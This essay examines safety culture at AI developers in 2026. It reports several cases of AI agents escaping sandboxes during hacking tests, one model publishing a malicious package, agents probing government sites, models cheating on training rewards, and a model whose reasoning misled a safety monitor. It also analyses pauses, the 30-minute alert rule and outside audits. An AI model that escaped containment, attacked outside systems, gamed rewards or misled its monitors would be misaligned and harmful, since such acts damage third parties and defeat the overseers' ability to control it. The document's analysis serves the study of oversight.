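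This is how an organisation should learn from a near-miss. OpenAI treated an unexpected failure as information about the model, and the model had to pass new tests before people could use it again. This is also evidence that OpenAI had both the will and the means to pause. One difference may be that the long-running model failed in front of its users, whereas the ExploitGym agents worked largely unwatched. However, the account is OpenAI's own, and companies have a reason to publicise the warnings they heeded. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

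### The August pause and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's response after 20 July was much more forceful. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August and added that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many other projects also remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard, and that rival developer Anthropic had since found similar breaches by its own models.

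In August, OpenAI paused part of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The intrusion was only one of the causes. On 7 August, OpenAI had determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy. Fortune reports that the policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause is therefore better evidence for the value of writing rules in advance than for OpenAI's ability to learn from a near-miss.

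OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The most severe alerts now page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

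On 27 June the run continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, uncertainty alone is a reason to stop, as it is for a submarine with missing weld records.

False alarms are likely to be the rule's weak point. If staff fail to clear ten false alarms a week on one training run, and each causes a two-hour pause, the run loses 20 of the week's 168 hours, or 12%. A manager with a deadline would have a strong incentive to ask for a less sensitive monitor or a longer time limit. It would then matter whether someone outside the project has to agree to the change.

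### The September escape and what followed

On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months and links it to agents that had probed government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to the 20 September incident.

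The September escape shows that OpenAI's containment was still unreliable after weeks of work on it. But the company responded better than it had in July, when it did not learn that its agents had entered another company's systems until a week after the intrusion ended. In September a monitor detected the escape, according to OpenAI, and managers stopped far more than the affected run. After the July repair, OpenAI had apparently relied on blocking the routes it knew about. This time, before training resumed on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of the sandbox, fixed the flaws they found and cut the models off from the internet.

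METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal systems again in a pilot review published on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. So many notifications make it harder to regard the Hugging Face intrusion as a freak event, though they also suggest that OpenAI was looking for such incidents.

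In November OpenAI introduced a central stop system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A model needs the system's permission each time it generates output, and a decision to stop it takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the models it covers stop too. Every task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the task is safe to run.

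This is the closest OpenAI has come to the Navy's system for certifying submarines, since a run can't start without evidence that it is safe. But the problem on 27 June was the lack of a decision to stop, not speed. Control Room's value will depend largely on who approves the safety cases and whether they can refuse one without harming their careers.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also suggested flexible limits on how far an AI system should be allowed to exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These limits would apply to future systems and would not determine who has the authority to halt a test today.

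### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, links them to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Their accounts of the reasons differ, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Korbak, who had coordinated with METR, wrote that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its secrets, which he denies. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

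OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the researchers' public letter described. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the design of its models, and that some of them had used disappearing messages. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

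The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect its designs, and disappearing messages make an investigation harder. But OpenAI would have a strong motive to deny retaliation if it had occurred, and it has not published its evidence.

The Hugging Face warnings failed partly because people who saw them did not raise them high enough, and the new alert system relies on people's willingness to interrupt expensive work. An engineer who is unsure why three outspoken colleagues lost their jobs has a reason to stay quiet, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. The researchers themselves wrote that they feared this effect. OpenAI doesn't want to argue the case in public, but it could let someone independent examine the evidence and tell staff whether it supports the dismissals.

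## Whether safety culture is eroding at AI developers

OpenAI mishandled several warnings in the summer of 2026, but that doesn't show that safety culture is eroding there or at other AI developers. Showing erosion requires comparing a developer's conduct with its own past conduct or with a standard it once kept. A company that never took a hazard seriously has a poor safety culture, and one that keeps the same precautions while its products grow more dangerous has an inadequate one, but neither culture has eroded.

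In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the companies building the most advanced AI are predisposed to drift towards failure, however capable their systems become. They draw four mechanisms from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents: production pressure, false reassurance from past success, information that stays inside individual units, and weakened outside oversight. They think all four now operate together at AI developers, and that a company could therefore complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

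### Four mechanisms of drift

The companies' own accounts are good evidence of production pressure. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by aidatumpoint, reports that when OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in mid-2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in a memo that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was producing training environments that spring, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, faster than its systems could vet them.

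Barkett and colleagues also claim that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as it did at NASA, but their support for this is weaker. Three of the four works they cite date from 2014 to 2018 and discuss how a race to build AI might unfold, so they can't document decisions made in 2026. OpenAI's decision in June to let a test continue after its agents had escaped isolation is a better example. But OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts moves the burden back.

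According to the argument about false reassurance, when a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. Each uneventful release then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. Such evidence can be weak. Anthropic's checks before release, for example, gave no warning of the behaviour that later led its models to attack real organisations. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution.

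This shows that good test results were a poor guide to safety, but it doesn't show that people relaxed because of them, which the mechanism also requires. The laboratory studies of near-misses make that plausible but don't establish it for any AI company. Developers also no longer have an uneventful record to rely on. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its isolated environment in 1.5% of test runs.

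OpenAI again provides a clear case of trapped information, since its on-call staff knew about the agents' message board but the leaders of incident response did not. Anthropic, by contrast, had mostly checked only samples of its old test records. It began a review of them on 23 July 2026 and by the next day had found three intrusions into other organisations' systems, some of them months old. Nobody had hidden the records or failed to pass them on, so better reporting lines would not have helped until someone read the unread records.

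Barkett and colleagues think weak oversight may be the most advanced of the four. Developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have complied, much as Boeing's employees certified parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA. Expertise also accumulates inside the companies, which makes it harder for outsiders to check their work. However, the FAA's oversight had been established for decades, whereas Barkett and colleagues call the governance of AI "embryonic". Oversight of AI developers can't have eroded if it barely existed, but its absence is still dangerous.

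### A young industry without settled standards

The wider argument has the same difficulty. The normalisation of deviance requires a standard to depart from, and NASA had one in the original design of its booster joint. None of the leading AI developers is much more than a decade old, and there is no agreed standard for how securely a company should isolate an AI agent during a hacking test. Barkett and colleagues reply that in such an industry, common practice becomes the standard, so conduct that would look deviant elsewhere passes as normal. That may be true, but it would show that standards were low from the start rather than that they have eroded.

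The objection is much weaker where a developer has set a standard for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep their hacking tests off the internet, and both have published policies on when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Outsiders can compare what the companies did with what they had promised, and each version of a policy with the one before it.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising deviance when it revises its safety policy. If it is learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If it is normalising deviance, revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive. Barkett and colleagues have not run this test, and with only a few revisions per company, one unusual change could determine the result.

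Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof" and that they cannot prove their case, because the full record of how an organisation drifted becomes available only after a disaster. Resignations and policy changes could also come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. An engineer can measure the erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI researchers also know much more about these risks than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues doubt that this awareness will protect companies whose structure stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

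In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) accept that AI developers can learn from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn against treating safety culture as an operating system that engineers can install. For example, experiments have found that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effect when the rest of the team can tell that the dissent is an exercise.

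Kroll and colleagues think permission to object is also insufficient. It matters more whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a particular concern as decisive, instead of arguing about it each time. An AI company that hired a nuclear inspector would gain little if managers could still debate whether to stop every time she raised an alarm.

### What departing staff have said

Former employees, unlike outsiders, can compare a company with its past from experience. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI act as people intend), resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that spring, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly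 marginalized". Both men described a decline, and what OpenAI did with its safety teams is at least compatible with their accounts.

According to Gizmodo, the team Leike led dissolved when he left, and its apparent successor disbanded in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced he was leaving. His teams now report to a vice-president in charge of both research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. Combining research and safety could involve safety staff earlier in a model's development, but it also puts them under managers responsible for producing new models, the opposite of the independence Barkett and colleagues recommend.

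David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current safety policy and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that he had resigned because the company's culture was broken. According to excerpts published by the newsletter thezvi, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of protection so that one human error could not cause a disaster.

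He also said that during a later failure of OpenAI's safeguards, a monitor raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand (华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*). This claim is more useful than a general verdict on culture because it could be checked against OpenAI's records. Robinson had considered staying to argue for change, but thought it nearly impossible at the company's pace (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*).

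Joshua Achiam, who was chief futurist at OpenAI until July, partly agreed. He called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and said Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about AI destroying humanity. But Achiam thought that practices that had worked a year earlier, for less capable models, were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Robinson also described the need for expertise from other industries as new.

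If they are right, OpenAI's main problem in 2026 was that its precautions were improving too slowly to keep up with its increasingly dangerous models, not that it had become less careful. thezvi disagrees that the need for better precautions is new, because a company should prepare for its next systems as well as its present ones. The remedy depends on the cause, because a company that has abandoned good habits can try to restore them, but one that has outgrown them needs new methods.

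Some resignations are weaker evidence about safety culture than the headlines suggest. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 after writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he did not specify why he was leaving. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. That warning is mainly about the technology, and an employee could believe it and still think Anthropic more careful than its rivals.

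People who resign in public are also a selected sample, because contented staff rarely write essays about their employer's safety culture and frightened staff may keep quiet. Suppose ten people a year publicly leave a company of 4,000 because of safety. That could happen if 2% of the staff thought its culture was broken and one in eight of those 80 people left publicly, or if 40% thought so and one in 160 of those 1,600 did. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the number of public resignations about how common the opinion is.

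Critics online have also demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they own and have sold. This information would be useful, since people who have already made their money risk less by speaking out. But what Robinson earned doesn't determine whether his statements about missing expertise and a slow shutdown are true, and those who stay also have money at stake.

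### The argument over iterative deployment

Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's justification, which depends on how AI advances. If AI advanced in one sudden leap, developers could practise only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI once held this view and cited it to explain why it had held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects AI to improve gradually and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

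Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed that history. He said in 2025 that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so the caution of that period was an example of iterative deployment (Fortune (2025)). After Robinson's essay, Brundage said he regretted helping to spread the term. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knew about, because this speeds up releases without speeding up learning.

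An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that Brundage had nothing to regret. He argued that iterative deployment had been a massive success, and that if AI is now too dangerous to develop much further, people found this out through that practice. He has a point, because many faults appear only when large numbers of people use a system.

Robinson had argued in his essay that the approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more powerful. He and roon could both be right about what has happened so far. With each release in the invented example below, a company learns enough to halve the chance of a serious failure, but the harm such a failure would do grows fivefold.

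| Release | Chance of a serious failure | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10% | 5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5% | 25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 125 | 3.1 |

Failures become rarer, so people inside the company see steady improvement, but the expected harm is about 16 times higher by the fourth release. Learning from failures is a sound policy only while it reduces their probability faster than new capabilities increase the harm each one does. The damage must also be repairable. Robinson warned of an irreversible loss of control, after which the company could not apply the lesson.

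His example of the Hugging Face intrusion only partly fits the argument, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. A company that stopped releasing products but kept testing such models the same way would still have run the same risk. The intrusion is better evidence against the broader habit of fixing safeguards after they fail.

OpenAI responded that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary (The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). Its pauses in August and September support the claim that it pauses when necessary, but the escapes that preceded them are hard to reconcile with the claim that it keeps its models within what it can safely manage and secure.

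### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution than OpenAI. thezvi writes that the difference is noticeable in conversation with technical staff, but that many others at Anthropic trust the company to muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. These are one commentator's impressions, and Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is better evidence.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did. In one test, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Neither of the two victims Anthropic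 had reached by publication had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's first explanation was fairly reassuring. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. It also noted that its newest model had stopped on its own when it realised its target was real, and cited this as one reason for "cautious optimism".

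In September, Anthropic withdrew much of its July account. Its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 continued its attack when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The newest model, which had stopped on its own in the July account, kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that it may have stopped the first time by luck.

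This is almost a textbook near-miss. A model happened to stop, and Anthropic took that as a sign that newer models were behaving better. Unlike most organisations in that position, Anthropic could replay the event many times and count how often it ended badly. NASA, for example, could not relaunch the same shuttle to see how often an O-ring would hold. Anthropic ran the replays within weeks and published a result that contradicted its earlier statement.

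Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which the company found while preparing records for METR, the outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed these and found nothing else as serious. But a model can mislead the AI that checks it. In a separate trial, one of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

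### A dropped pledge and several pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument for such a change is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals get ahead. But the new condition removes the pledge when competition is close, which is when the pledge mattered most.

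Anthropic's other decisions that year look quite different. The table applies Barkett and colleagues' test by listing what prompted each one.

| When (2026) | What Anthropic did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded three days of a model's training | Signs that the model was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly |
| February | Dropped its pledge to pause | Competition from other developers |
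| April | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | More flawed environments than its reviewers could fix |
| From April | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Growing exposure to attack |
| July and August | Paused hacking tests, then higher-risk training environments for several weeks | OpenAI's disclosure and its own incidents |

Four of the five decisions followed information about safety or security, and some interrupted other work. While the 150 engineers were away, product teams stopped work on most new features. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and resumed using them only after fixing them. A company that had stopped caring about safety would probably not have done this.

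But simply counting the decisions would be misleading. The freezes and pauses were temporary, while the pledge was supposed to determine whether Anthropic would stop at all. The engineers' security work also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because better security protects its models from theft. And the reasons given for most of these decisions come from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic did not reassign engineers in response to the incidents, although a reader of the August announcement might conclude from the timing that it did. To its credit, it had recognised a growing danger before it knew of any harm. But its April effort overlooked hacking tests run by partners, where the danger was among the greatest and where the intrusions occurred.

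Some reviewers had dismissed warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This is the closest thing to complacency in Anthropic's account, though overload might also explain it. At the end of August, Anthropic said it was tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. It suspects that the flaws left in the environments contributed to the incidents. In an experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and the model would then break out of simulated isolation and attack other systems. This suggests that neglecting quality checks can make a model more dangerous.

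Anthropic's record therefore suggests that it became more willing to interrupt its work for a specific safety problem, but less willing to promise that it would stop while competitors continued.

### Meta, Google and the staff who stayed

Meta has an older record of discouraging bad news. Kroll and colleagues recall that its former chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", and that a former employee, Frances Haugen, testified that the company had ignored internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. That history concerns social media. Meta has since delayed one of its Muse AI models over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In September 2026, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

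Google and Meta both released new models around the time of Robinson's essay, and thezvi thought the releases might make it harder to slow the industry. Competitive models add to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, but releasing them doesn't show that Google or Meta skipped any precautions.

In November, current employees also raised concerns. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Some believed the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models (Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*). Several worried that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were and would choose profit over safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

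These accounts weaken the objection that only people who resign complain. They resemble what workers at Texas City told a consultancy in the months before the explosion there. But the consultancy surveyed 1,080 people, whereas a journalist's sources choose to talk to her. Two dozen worried people at two large companies could represent a small minority of the research staff or most of it.

In response, OpenAI said it had introduced safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, and pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't automatically make it safe. That summer's incidents support Anthropic's point, since they all happened during tests. Debating whether to release a model can therefore distract from whether to run it at all.

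### Safeguards at the end of 2026

Competition is the pressure a single company can do least about. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. If rivals slowed too, a cautious company would lose less by waiting. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", though he also said that unsafe laboratories should shut. Huang profits from faster development and Amodei's company could benefit if its competitors slowed, so their interests don't show which of them is right.

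Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work within the company, and Altman promised to match this. Anthropic's agreement with METR illustrates what such access can involve. METR may examine records from beyond the period of the four incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

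This is much broader than OpenAI's first outside review, which covered a single week of its agents' activity. Access to employees matters because records of what a model did rarely show why a manager let it continue. But METR works by invitation, and the investigation's published terms give it no power to stop anything. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators whose access and funding do not depend on the companies they examine. The US submarine programme goes further by letting the technical and safety offices halt certification.

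OpenAI has a body above its managers with formal authority. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September and sits on the committee that has the final say on safety decisions, 华尔街见闻 reports. He had written that rapid progress carried a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. His appointment gives some power to a prominent person worried about that risk, but the committee can block a dangerous run only if staff tell it about the danger in time.

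Staff therefore need a safe way to reach people outside their own management. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them to someone not under pressure to release the product. Anthropic has allowed employees to speak to METR, which is a useful start, but the permission covers only one investigation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has made it less clear what contact with outsiders the company permits, because the company and the researchers disagree about what the three did wrong.

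One AI developer has already learned from another's report of an incident. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on 21 July, and Anthropic started searching its own tests two days later and found the first three intrusions almost at once. In 1974, by contrast, the crew of TWA flight 514 never received another airline's warning about a misleading landing clearance. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own tests and promised to publish findings about its models regularly, with clear criteria for what it reports.

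These disclosures are largely voluntary, and a company that expects lawsuits or is about to go public may be less willing to make them. Legal duties could make reporting more reliable if they covered near-misses. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware. That threshold could exclude every incident Anthropic disclosed in 2026, depending on how regulators judged what each incident could have led to.

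The US government has so far relied on promises from AI developers. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to police themselves. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor who checks only whether those bodies exist would repeat the mistake of regulators at Davis-Besse and Boeing, who took compliance as a sign of safety.

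An auditor could learn more by having independent experts recheck a random sample of 200 warnings that reviewers dismissed each quarter. If the experts found 20 real problems in one sample and 40 in the next, the increase would be unlikely to be chance, and managers would have evidence, before anyone was hurt, that checking had become less careful. If the number of real problems fell while the reviewers' workload grew, that would be evidence against erosion. Anthropic has found that some of its reviewers dismissed real problems, so it could start with its own records.
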